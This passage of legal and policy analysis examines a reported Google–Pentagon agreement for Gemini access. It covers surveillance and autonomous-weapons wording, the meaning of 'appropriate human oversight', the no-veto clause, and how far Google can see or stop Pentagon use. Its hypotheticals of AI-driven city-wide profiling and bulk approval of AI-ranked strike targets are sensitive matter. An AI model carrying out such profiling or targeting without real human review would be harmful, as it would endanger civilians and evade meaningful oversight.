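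Some Google researchers read the sentence the same way. One at Google DeepMind called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted by Axios. After resigning, the researcher repeated in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the "should not" language is not binding. These statements add little to Bullock's analysis because the researcher is not a lawyer, learned of the signing from a group chat, and doesn't claim to have seen any contract text beyond what the press reported.

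A reader could, however, fairly take this sentence as a promise. It appears in a signed agreement, begins with "the parties agree" and concerns how one party will use what the other supplies. Courts interpret a contract by asking what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood, and they sometimes treat "should" as mandatory when the context calls for it.

Courts also try to give every term in a contract some effect, an approach supported by the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. The sentence would have no effect if the Pentagon could ignore it whenever it liked, and the experienced lawyers on both sides presumably had a reason to include it. The Restatement also calls for courts to give great weight to the parties' main purpose where they can identify it, and a sentence about what the AI is for is good evidence of that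 purpose.

This argument shows that the sentence must have some effect, but that effect needn't be a ban. The phrase "is not intended for" can help protect Google from liability, as in an ordinary software license. The sentence can also help a court interpret vaguer terms, which seems to be its most realistic legal use. Suppose the Pentagon asked Google, under the safety-settings clause, to switch off a filter so that an agency could profile millions of Americans with no human review. Google could reply that both parties had agreed that the system was not intended for this, so its duty to help didn't cover it. A court could accept this reply without deciding that the Pentagon had promised anything.

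Google might also invoke the duty of good faith, which is part of every contract. It could argue that the Pentagon acts in bad faith if it builds a whole program around a use that both sides agreed should not happen. That argument would be hard to win, because federal courts are reluctant to use good faith to create duties missing from the written terms. The Pentagon could also cite a written term that permits any lawful purpose.

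Bullock is therefore probably right that neither use would breach the contract. The Decoder overstates the point when it says the phrase carries "no legal weight", because a statement of purpose can affect how a court reads the other clauses.

Bullock's conclusion also depends on the verb "should" in a text that only one source has described. Google's public statement also uses "should not", but this is limited support, because a company would naturally write "should" to the press whatever its contract said. Another term in the agreement could also change the answer. For example, if another section required the government to comply with all stated limits on use, a court might well treat the "should not" sentence as one of those limits.

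### Does human oversight excuse surveillance as well?

The qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes after two uses joined by "or", so it may apply to both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, or only to autonomous weapons.

Suppose the Pentagon has Gemini search the location records of every phone in Ohio for people who attend protests, and an officer checks each name before anyone acts on it. Assume that this counts as domestic mass surveillance and that the officer's checks count as appropriate oversight and control. If the qualifier applies only to weapons, the sentence discourages the program despite the officer's checks. If it applies to both uses, the sentence doesn't discourage the program. The choice of reading matters only for supervised surveillance, because both readings discourage unsupervised surveillance and treat autonomous weapons the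 same way.

Judges have rules of thumb for this problem, known as canons of construction, and two of them point in opposite directions:

- The last-antecedent rule applies a qualifier at the end of a list only to the item immediately before it. This would leave domestic mass surveillance discouraged in all circumstances.
- The series-qualifier canon applies a qualifier at the end of a list of parallel items to every item. This would make supervised surveillance acceptable.

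The US Supreme Court has used both canons. *Lockhart v. United States* (2016) concerned a sentencing law that listed three kinds of sexual offense and ended with the words "involving a minor or ward". Six justices applied those words only to the last offense, while two dissenters would have applied them to all three. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a case about automated phone calls, the Court interpreted a definition of equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator". It applied the closing phrase to both verbs, partly because a comma separated the phrase from them. Both cases were about statutes, but courts use the same canons on contracts.

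Everyday English is no more consistent. "Employees should not take the car or the van without permission" plainly requires permission for both vehicles. "Guests should not smoke or swim without a lifeguard present" has the same structure, but nobody would conclude that guests may smoke if a lifeguard is present. Readers go by what makes sense, but that doesn't settle the question here because people can oversee a surveillance program as well as a weapon.

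Several details favor applying the qualifier only to weapons. The reported text has no comma before "without", unlike the law in *Duguid*, but this is weak evidence, since someone may have dropped the comma when copying the text. Human control is also a standard theme of weapons policy. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026), written during the negotiations, mentions a human in the loop only in connection with weapons, but it summarizes the proposed language briefly and may have left something out.

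The case for applying the qualifier to both uses seems somewhat stronger. "Without appropriate human oversight and control" describes how someone uses the system, so it naturally modifies the verb "used", which governs both items. This reading also restricts less, so it fits better with a contract that allows any lawful purpose. If Google proposed the language, as The Information's report on the talks suggests, a court that found it truly ambiguous might interpret it against Google as the drafter, though courts give that rule less weight when two well-advised parties have negotiated the text.

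Google could have cleared up the ambiguity in public but didn't. Like the contract, its statement to reporters lists surveillance, then weaponry, then the condition about human oversight, leaving it unclear whether the condition also applies to surveillance. Anyone who reads the statement as a flat rejection of domestic mass surveillance is assuming the interpretation more favorable to Google's reputation.

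### Which clause prevails?

The lawful-purpose clause permits any lawful use, while the sentence on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons discourages two uses that may be lawful. If that sentence is only advice, the clauses don't conflict, and the Pentagon could disregard the advice and still rely on the permission for any use that is lawful.

If a court decided that the sentence was binding, the sentence would conflict with the clause that permits any lawful purpose. The court would probably follow the sentence, because courts usually give specific terms more weight than general ones. The Pentagon could then use Gemini for any lawful purpose except the two named uses, subject to the qualifier about oversight.

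But Google would have to show that the sentence is binding before this rule could help. Courts try to reconcile a contract's terms before letting one override another, and they could easily do so here by reading "should not" as advice. The lawful-purpose clause is therefore likely to prevail. The no-veto clause would make a court even more cautious about finding a restriction that Google could enforce against lawful operations.

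Other parts of the contract could change this. Government contracts often include an order of precedence, which sets which section prevails when two conflict. Nobody has reported one for Google's agreement or for the contract it amends.

Even if the sentence were binding, the Pentagon could try to narrow it by arguing that oversight is "appropriate" whenever it meets existing law and policy. Almost any lawful use would then comply. Howard and Versweyveld found a similar problem in OpenAI's contract, which bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". They concluded that the ban therefore adds little to the permission for all lawful purposes. Google's sentence doesn't mention law or policy, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its interpretation of "appropriate" to reach the same result.

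### What a binding version would look like

A drafter who wanted to prohibit both uses might have written:

> Notwithstanding any other term of this Agreement, the Government shall not use the AI System, or allow others to use it, (a) for domestic mass surveillance, with or without human oversight; or (b) for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control.

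"The Government shall not use" imposes a duty on the government. "Or allow others to use it" extends that duty to contractors and other agencies that get access through the Pentagon. "Notwithstanding any other term" makes the ban override the lawful-purpose clause, so a court wouldn't need to decide which prevails. Because of the lettering, the oversight condition applies only to weapons. A drafter who wanted to permit supervised surveillance could put the condition before (a), which would at least make that choice obvious to readers.

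Procurement law would have allowed a clause like this. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman argues that contractors can sometimes restrict how the government uses their products. The scope of any restriction depends on the type of contract and what the parties negotiate. This does not show whether the Pentagon would have agreed to such a clause with Google.

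Changing the verb alone would not be enough. OpenAI's amended terms use "shall not" but also include "intentionally", a qualifier that Tillipman warns may nullify the prohibition. The Pentagon could describe information about particular Americans as an incidental product of a broader task, and the dispute would then be about how to characterize that task. The version above omits "intentionally" but does not define "domestic mass surveillance" or "appropriate". Pentagon lawyers who took a narrow view of surveillance and a relaxed view of oversight could still approve many uses that the ban seems to rule out.

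## What would count as domestic mass surveillance or as appropriate human oversight?

The reported text defines neither "domestic mass surveillance" nor "appropriate human oversight and control", and neither phrase has a settled meaning in US law. If the Pentagon interprets them using existing rules, the sentence on surveillance and weapons discourages very little. Current law leaves room for agencies to buy records on millions of Americans and have a model analyze them, and current policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each target. The phrases' ordinary meanings would rule out much more, and a court would have good reasons to prefer the ordinary meaning, at least for surveillance.

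### The law on watching Americans

Congress has never passed a general ban on mass surveillance, and "domestic mass surveillance" isn't a standard term in American law, as Zvi points out. Existing rules mostly depend on how the government gets information. Few restrict how it analyzes information it already holds, and that analysis is what Gemini would do.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a judge's warrant to make a search reasonable. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this protection to phone location history, so police generally need a warrant to demand a week of a suspect's records from a phone company. But the Court declined to rule on collection for foreign affairs or national security. *Carpenter* also concerned records the government had demanded, and Pentagon lawyers have approved buying similar records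 without a warrant.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretaps and similar surveillance for intelligence purposes. Under the ordinary procedure, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes, the government applies to a special court for an order against one target and has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The government is therefore very unlikely to get such an order for a whole city. But FISA mainly regulates intercepting communications, so it doesn't cover most of the records that an agency can buy.

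Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, removes the need for individual court orders when the target is a foreigner abroad. The court approves general procedures for up to a year, and phone and internet companies must then hand over the communications of the targets the agencies choose. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect Americans' messages with those targets, and they can search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. Courts disagree about whether such searches are constitutional. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* cites a 2019 appeals court opinion and a 2024 district court ruling that support a warrant requirement, but the surveillance court has rejected one.

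Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law lets existing court approvals remain in force until they expire. The surveillance court gave its latest approval on 17 March, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*. On the same day, the court found major compliance problems affecting Americans' constitutional rights, according to a senator in the Congressional Record (2026).

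Senior members of both parties want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives in January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, opposes renewal without major reforms. Many privacy advocates want those reforms to include a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to put a renewal in the annual defense bill. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to return to individual orders after March. Two Republican committee chairs have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap.

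Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers intelligence work more broadly than FISA does. It lets agencies collect information about US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents) only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Pentagon's procedures, in a 2016 manual for its intelligence units, require an authorized mission and limit how long a unit can keep the information. They also call for extra scrutiny when a unit expects to collect a lot of sensitive information about Americans. But the manual allows units to collect "publicly available" information for an authorized mission. It defines that term to include information the public can buy, so a data broker's files can qualify.

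The order was evidently still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract cited it. The president can amend it without Congress, and it gives nobody a right to sue. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security also bars AI from enabling "unauthorized surveillance", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That probably changes little, since the executive branch authorizes most of its own programs under the rules above.

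### Buying data without a warrant

Data brokers get much of what they sell from phone apps, advertisers and cars. When Wyden asked in 2021 about the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of location data, the Pentagon replied that the agency's lawyers had approved them, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Wyden says that the Pentagon has bought and analyzed Americans' location and web browsing data for years.

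AI companies don't always understand this part of the law. OpenAI's national security chief publicly claimed that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept refuted this by citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described government agencies, including the Pentagon, collecting such data.

Privacy advocates call the gap the data broker loophole. The House passed a bill to close it in 2024, but the Senate didn't. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, again called for closing it during the 2026 debate over Section 702, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*. The loophole was still open in early December.

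The loophole matters more now that a language model can analyze the data the government buys. Ordinary database software could already match two lists that share a phone number, but brokers' records rarely share an identifier. A location file might contain only an advertising ID for a phone that is at one address at night and at a hospital on weekdays. A browsing file might use a different ID, and a court record might misspell the owner's name. A model can work out that all three probably concern the same nurse, then write a paragraph about the nurse's debts, religion and friends. It also lets an officer with no training in data analysis ask questions about the data in plain English.

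An analyst who spent an hour on each person would need about 200 years of full-time work to profile a city of 400,000. Many copies of a model running at once could finish in days. They would make mistakes, such as merging the records of two people with the same name, but an agency looking for leads might tolerate that. Legal experts told Nolan that feeding purchased data to AI is in practice mass surveillance and is currently lawful. EPIC (2026) warns that the government now wants to use AI on both purchased data and Section 702 data about Americans.

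### What the phrase could mean

The Pentagon could read "mass surveillance" most narrowly by borrowing a definition from FISA. As Carson, the former Army general counsel, summarizes it, surveillance under FISA means using a device to acquire the contents of communications, which would leave out purchased location records. The argument is weaker for Google's reported sentence, which doesn't mention FISA. The statute also defines "electronic surveillance", not "mass surveillance", and courts usually give an undefined phrase its ordinary meaning unless it is a term of art.

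The Pentagon could also argue that the phrase covers only unlawful surveillance, but that reading would make the phrase redundant, because the lawful-purpose clause already excludes unlawful uses.

In ordinary English, building files on most of a city's residents is mass surveillance, wherever the data came from. Other cases are harder to classify. "Domestic" could refer to where people are, which would cover a Canadian tourist in Florida, or to their nationality, which would cover an American student in Paris. The Pentagon would presumably describe Section 702 collection as foreign because it targets foreigners abroad, even though Gemini could search the results for information about Americans. "Mass" could refer to the number of people whose records are searched or the number singled out. For example, Gemini could search the phone records of everyone in a city, hundreds of thousands of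 people, and return only the 40 phones that were near a bombing.

### Example: profiling a city's residents

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit buys a year of location, browsing and shopping records covering a city of 400,000. It has Gemini write a profile of every resident and flag anyone with possible ties to a foreign extremist group. Gemini flags 200 people, and an officer reads their profiles before sending any names to the FBI.

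Government lawyers could defend each step under existing law. The unit bought the records, and the Pentagon's view is that the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant for purchased records. The unit didn't intercept communications, so FISA doesn't apply. Counterterrorism is an authorized mission under Executive Order 12333, although the volume of data about Americans should prompt a closer internal review. A judge might reject the Fourth Amendment argument, as Toh and Ayoub would like, but the residents would probably never learn enough to sue.

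Whether the surveillance and weapons sentence discourages the program depends on how one reads "domestic mass surveillance":

| Reading | Does it cover the program? | What it leaves open to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting communications, as in FISA | No | Any analysis of purchased data, on any number of people |
| Unlawful surveillance only | Only if buying or analyzing the data is illegal | Everything the government's lawyers approve, unless a court disagrees |
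| Ordinary meaning, counting everyone whose records Gemini searches | Yes | Inquiries into particular suspects |
| Ordinary meaning, counting only the people Gemini singles out | Arguably not, though Gemini did profile everyone | City-wide searches that produce short lists |

Counting everyone whose records Gemini searches seems most natural, because the unit now has a file on every resident, including the 399,800 whose profiles no officer has read.

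The officer's check could still make the program acceptable under the agreement if the condition about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons. The Pentagon's weapons policy offers no guidance on how much oversight of surveillance is appropriate. The nearest comparison may be FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data. FBI staff get approval for these searches from inside the bureau, under procedures that Congress wrote into law in 2024, and don't need a judge's approval. By that standard, a supervisor's signature on the whole program might count as appropriate oversight. A stricter standard would require a person to check that there was a reason to look at each resident, which would make it pointless to profile everyone.

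### The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that an operator has selected. Anyone who authorizes or operates either kind must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

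The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon is exempt. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, told Breaking Defense that the procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light, because they would know which steps to follow.

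The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming attacks. They also cover autonomous systems that use non-lethal force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

Sometimes only a policy choice determines whether a weapon needs review or is exempt. The Pentagon fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could select targets by themselves, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

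The directive may soon change. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update by 3 September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum aims in part to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego warned that a hasty revision could shorten testing and weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment. If "appropriate" in Google's agreement means whatever Pentagon policy requires, the Pentagon could lower the standard without asking Google.

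Congress might set a firmer standard for human oversight. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to clarify the phrase in its June draft of the defense bill, which would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

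These rules mostly concern what a weapon must allow its operator to do. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observes that the bill doesn't detail what human judgment would look like. An operator could therefore have every tool on the list and still approve targets without looking at them. The House and Senate were still negotiating the final defense bill on 18 November.

### Is "oversight and control" stricter than "judgment"?

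Google's reported wording resembles the directive's but replaces "judgment" with "oversight and control". Judgment involves deciding questions such as whether a building is a military target and whether an attack would kill too many civilians. Oversight can be more distant, as when an officer watches a dashboard or reviews a sample of strikes the next morning without deciding anything about a particular target.

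"Control" is stronger, because it suggests that a person can direct the system or stop it. The US government has avoided that word in its policy. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it said that human judgment over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon, and that people can exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A lawyer for Google could therefore argue that "control" demands more than the directive does.

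The directive requires judgment "over the use of force", but the reported sentence in the agreement also leaves open what people must oversee and control. An engineer who can switch Gemini off arguably controls it, even if nobody checks the targets it produces.

"Appropriate" weakens the condition further. According to Zvi, Anthropic objected to a related phrase when the Pentagon offered in negotiations to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate", because Anthropic's lawyers thought those words would let the Pentagon escape the commitment. Google's reported wording is a little better because "appropriate" describes the oversight and control that people must have, so the Pentagon can argue about how much is appropriate but would struggle to argue that none is.

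### Where does the person have to be?

According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told The Information that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to step in between identifying a target and ordering fire. A person could instead approve the weapon's rules before a mission, watch the weapon during the mission and stop it if something goes wrong.

The Navy's Phalanx gun can already fire without anyone approving each shot. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at missiles approaching a ship while the crew supervises. Waiting for approval could give a missile time to hit the ship. The directive exempts this kind of defensive weapon from senior review, so the Pentagon clearly thinks oversight can be appropriate even when nobody approves individual targets.

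This supports Toh's reading, but the Phalanx has a narrow job, firing at fast objects heading for a ship, so its crew can predict fairly well what it will attack. A drone that searches a city for enemy fighters will face situations that its operators didn't foresee. The same light supervision could be appropriate for the Phalanx but reckless for the drone. The reported sentence doesn't distinguish between such cases, and the Pentagon would initially decide what oversight is appropriate for each.

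The words "and control" don't rule out Toh's view either, since a person who can abort a strike has some control over it. That control is of little use if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to notice a mistake.

The military's thinking seems to be moving toward lighter supervision. Bloomberg obtained a revised targeting doctrine in June, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), humans still initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Both outlets are Russian and Sputnik is state-owned, so these details need some caution. If they are accurate, the Pentagon already considers AI-initiated actions compatible with human control.

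### What does "including target selection" add?

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted from the 2012 directive, already includes selecting targets. The phrase "(including target selection)" would therefore be redundant if it referred only to what such a weapon does. This is a reason to prefer the wider reading, which also covers software that selects targets for other weapons. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May that models like Gemini were too slow and too large to run on a drone, so helping people choose targets is also the more realistic use.

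Even on that wider reading, Gemini might not be "selecting" anything. The 2012 directive defined target selection as determining that a particular target or group of targets is to be engaged. It treated finding and prioritizing possible targets as functions separate from selection, which a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that Gemini only recommends targets and that the officer who approves them does the selecting. That argument is plausible if the officer really chooses, but much less so if the officer accepts whatever Gemini ranks first.

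### Example: approving strike targets in bulk

Suppose Gemini combines drone footage, intercepted calls and phone locations to rank 900 possible targets in a war abroad. An officer has one hour to approve the top 300 for strikes by crewed aircraft, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The officer opens a few entries, finds nothing wrong and approves the rest together.

If Gemini is right about 95% of the 300 targets, 15 are mistakes. The officer is unlikely to find most of them by opening a few entries. Toh and Ayoub warn that commanders and operators, who are generally meant to verify AI-generated targets independently, may become too willing to defer to the machine.

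The crewed aircraft aren't autonomous weapons, so if the sentence covers only target selection by autonomous weapons, it doesn't discourage any of this. The directive probably doesn't apply either, because it regulates weapon systems and this is software for planning strikes.

If the sentence covers target selection for any weapon, the result depends on what counts as appropriate oversight and control. The Pentagon could treat the officer's approval as enough, since a person with authority saw the list and could have rejected it. On Toh's reading, the Pentagon might not even need that approval. A commander could set the criteria in advance and let the strikes go ahead while an officer watched, ready to call them off.

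Under a stricter reading, oversight would be appropriate only if the officer had enough time and information to disagree. Twelve seconds is too short to examine the evidence that a house contains a weapons store and no family, so bulk approval would not qualify. Gemini could still rank the targets, but an officer would have to review the evidence for each one before ordering a strike.

The law of war supports this stricter reading to some extent, because commanders must take feasible precautions to verify that they are attacking military targets. If a court or military lawyer thought bulk approval fell short of this duty, they could call the strikes unlawful, and the lawful-purpose clause wouldn't cover them. But what is feasible depends on the circumstances. If the targets were mobile missile launchers about to fire, the Pentagon could argue that it had only 12 seconds. That argument would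 be much weaker for warehouses it had been watching for a month.

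## What can Google do if it objects to a use?

Google could do very little about a use while it was going on. If a Pentagon officer were approving strike targets in bulk from a list that Gemini had ranked, Google would first have to find out, which is hard on a classified network. It would then need a right to intervene, which the agreement apparently doesn't give it. Google has more freedom before it signs a contract and when one expires.

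### What the no-veto clause takes away

According to Transformer, which published the fullest wording of the no-veto clause, the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful "operational decision-making". If a commander decides to bomb a weapons store that Gemini helped find, Google can't require its approval for the strike or call it off.

For lawful operations, the no-veto clause also makes it very hard to argue that the agreement implies some means for Google to enforce the surveillance and weapons sentence. Without the clause, Google's lawyers might have argued that the sentence would be pointless if Google had no way to enforce it.

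"Does not confer" is weaker than a waiver, though. The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto decisions, but Google doesn't give up any such right it has from elsewhere. If "Agreement" refers only to the April amendment, a right in the older contract could survive, although nobody has reported one. Google can also still ask questions, complain in private and perhaps claim money afterwards, because none of these would control or veto a decision.

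The clause doesn't cover unlawful decisions, but it doesn't give Google a veto over them either. Any such right would have to come from another term or from general law. The Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to decide whether a decision was lawful.

The word "operational" also leaves Google some room to object. In ordinary military usage, operations are missions and the planning behind them. Copying Gemini onto another contractor's servers, or using its answers to train a competing model, looks more like a licensing matter. If the agreement restricts such things, Google could enforce the restriction without interfering in any mission. A standing program that profiles Americans is harder to categorize, because Google could call it data processing and the Pentagon could call it an intelligence operation. The Pentagon's view would prevail at first, and judges who later heard the case would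 probably be cautious about overruling it, since American courts traditionally defer to the military on how it conducts operations.

It's also unclear whether switching Gemini off would count as a veto. Google could argue that it had only withdrawn a service, because the commander could still order the strike using other tools. The Pentagon would reply that losing a system partway through a mission can stop it. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has complained that restrictions in earlier AI contracts threatened to paralyze missions in real time, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. If a court thought the clause was meant to prevent such disruption, it would probably side with the Pentagon over a sudden shutdown. Google would have a better case if it gave several months' notice.

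### Is this what any arms supplier accepts?

Hegseth compared Anthropic's restrictions to being told that the military could not use a particular aircraft for a mission, according to Fox News. On this view, an AI supplier, like a company that builds bombers, has no veto over how the military uses its product unless the contract provides one. Google would therefore have no veto even without the no-veto clause.

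This is mostly right as a matter of law, and it is a good reason not to see the clause as an extraordinary surrender. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because a manufacturer can't ground a bomber remotely after handing it over, while a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can refuse requests or suspend an account. The company therefore gives up something when it agrees that it has no right to do so.

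Commercial software is also a closer comparison than bombers, since Google describes what it supplies as "commercial models". In Washington Technology, Tillipman explains that when an agency buys a commercial product under the ordinary procurement rules, the supplier's standard terms, including its acceptable-use policy, are the starting point. An agency that wants broader rights has to bargain for them and often pay more. The Pentagon seems to have obtained such rights from Google through the lawful-purpose clause.

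### What can Google see?

Whoever operates the server that runs Gemini can usually log the requests and answers. The term "API access" describes how the Pentagon's software connects to Gemini, but doesn't specify who operates the server or can read the logs.

Google's statement that it provides access "including on Google infrastructure" narrows this down only a little. It suggests that some of the servers belong to Google and that others may not. Google's equipment could also sit inside a government building, cut off from the rest of the company, since Google Distributed Cloud can run that way. Google hasn't explained which arrangement it uses for classified work. The main possibilities differ a lot:

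| Arrangement | Who could read the requests? | Could Google cut off access? |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff with security clearances run the servers in a Google data center | Those staff, if the agreement lets them keep and read logs | Yes, technically |
| Google staff with security clearances run an isolated installation at a government site | Those staff, on the same condition | Only through staff whom the government admits to the site |
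| Government staff or another contractor run an isolated installation | The government and its contractor | No, but Google could withhold updates unless it has promised them |

The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* says that Google can't see requests or answers on an isolated network. That is true of the last arrangement but not always true of the others.

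Anthropic and OpenAI have given very different accounts of how much they can see of the Pentagon's use of their models. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says it can run software that monitors use and can verify that the Pentagon respects its limits, with the help of its own cleared staff. Both companies had reasons to say what they did. Anthropic was rebutting the government's claim that it was a security risk, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, and OpenAI was trying to calm a public backlash. But both accounts could be accurate, because the companies may have deployed their models differently.

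Even if cleared Google staff can read the logs, Google's management may learn nothing. An engineer who saw a troubling request could raise it with the Pentagon but might commit a crime by describing it to an executive who lacks the right clearance. The logs also may not show why someone made a request. Someone who asks Gemini which trucks visited a warehouse twice last week could be planning an air strike or looking for missing supplies.

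A US airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

### The employees' letter

Google employees focused on this problem in the letter they sent to Pichai on the day Google signed. Many of the 600-plus signatories worked at Google DeepMind, according to *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a Washington Post report reprinted in News India Times. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. About two-thirds agreed to be named, and the rest stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan.

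The signatories wanted Google to reject all classified work. They called this the only way to guarantee that the company would not become associated with harms such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. "Otherwise, such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them," they wrote. One organizer said in a statement that "classified workloads are by definition opaque", according to The News' *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. The letter also asked Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts in full and to set up a permanent ethics board that included employees (Quartz, 2026).

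The argument that Google can't know how the Pentagon uses Gemini is very strong if the government runs an isolated installation, and weaker if cleared Google staff run the servers. The argument that Google can't stop a use doesn't depend on where Gemini runs, because under the no-veto clause Google may know exactly what the Pentagon is doing and still have no right to stop it. The employees wrote their letter before the press had reported that clause, so they predicted this term fairly well.

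Rejecting classified work would have kept Gemini away from intercepted calls and most targeting, which is a large part of what the signatories feared but not all of it. The location records that data brokers sell aren't necessarily classified, so a unit could begin a surveillance program with them on the Pentagon's unclassified portal, which already had Gemini.

Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer who signed the letter, said that management had mainly responded to such concerns by encouraging staff to trust it to sign good contracts. The disclosure demanded in the letter would have let staff check the contracts. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, citing The Information, reports that the full details of this agreement are classified, so Google may have been unable to meet that demand.

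### Could Google take the Pentagon to court?

Suppose a newspaper reveals that the Pentagon used Gemini to profile every resident of a city, and Google's lawyers conclude that the program was illegal. Google generally couldn't sue over the residents' Fourth Amendment rights, because those rights belong to the residents. It could try to sue for breach of contract, arguing that the lawful-purpose clause didn't permit the program.

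Under an ordinary federal contract, Google would follow the Contract Disputes Act, a 1978 law on claims between the government and its suppliers. It would submit a claim to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. The officer would consult government lawyers before ruling, as the Air Force's rules in *Subpart 5333.2* require for a final decision. Google could then appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Tillipman points out that Google would typically have to keep supplying the service during the dispute.

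If Google won a lawsuit, it would usually get money, and probably not much, because damages compensate a company for what it has lost. The Pentagon would presumably have paid for its Gemini requests, including the illegal ones, so Google would have to prove some other loss, such as customers who left after the news came out.

Google's agreement is probably an other transaction agreement, though, and the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to those, according to slides for company lawyers from the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2025). Google would then have only the dispute procedure it negotiated, if any. The parties could have copied the Act's procedure or agreed that a senior Pentagon official would make the final decision.

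It isn't certain which court could hear the case. McDowell, in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, says disputes over the performance of other transaction agreements fall into a "jurisdictional black hole". McDowell proposes requiring a clause in each agreement that entitles the company to money for a breach, so that the Court of Federal Claims clearly has power to hear the claim. That would help a supplier recover money, but it would not help one that wants the government to stop a use.

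Courts very rarely order the government to stop doing something because it has broken a contract. In August 2026, Anthropic persuaded a federal judge to overturn its designation as a supply-chain risk, but that case was about how the government had punished the company, not how it had used Claude.

Secrecy makes a lawsuit even harder. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence when disclosure would endanger national security. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) arose after the Navy canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft. The two manufacturers argued that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court held that judges couldn't decide that argument without exposing secrets, so it left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. If a court did the same to Google, the Pentagon could keep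 using Gemini as before.

This problem would not arise in every dispute. Lawyers with clearances can argue about classified contracts, and a dispute over an unpaid bill might not involve any secrets. But a dispute over what the Pentagon asked Gemini to do on a secret network would almost certainly involve them.

### Could Google end the contract?

The government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience, but the supplier has no matching right. The parties to an "other transaction" agreement can negotiate their own exit terms. OpenAI says it could terminate its own deal if the government broke the terms. Nobody has reported whether Google could do the same.

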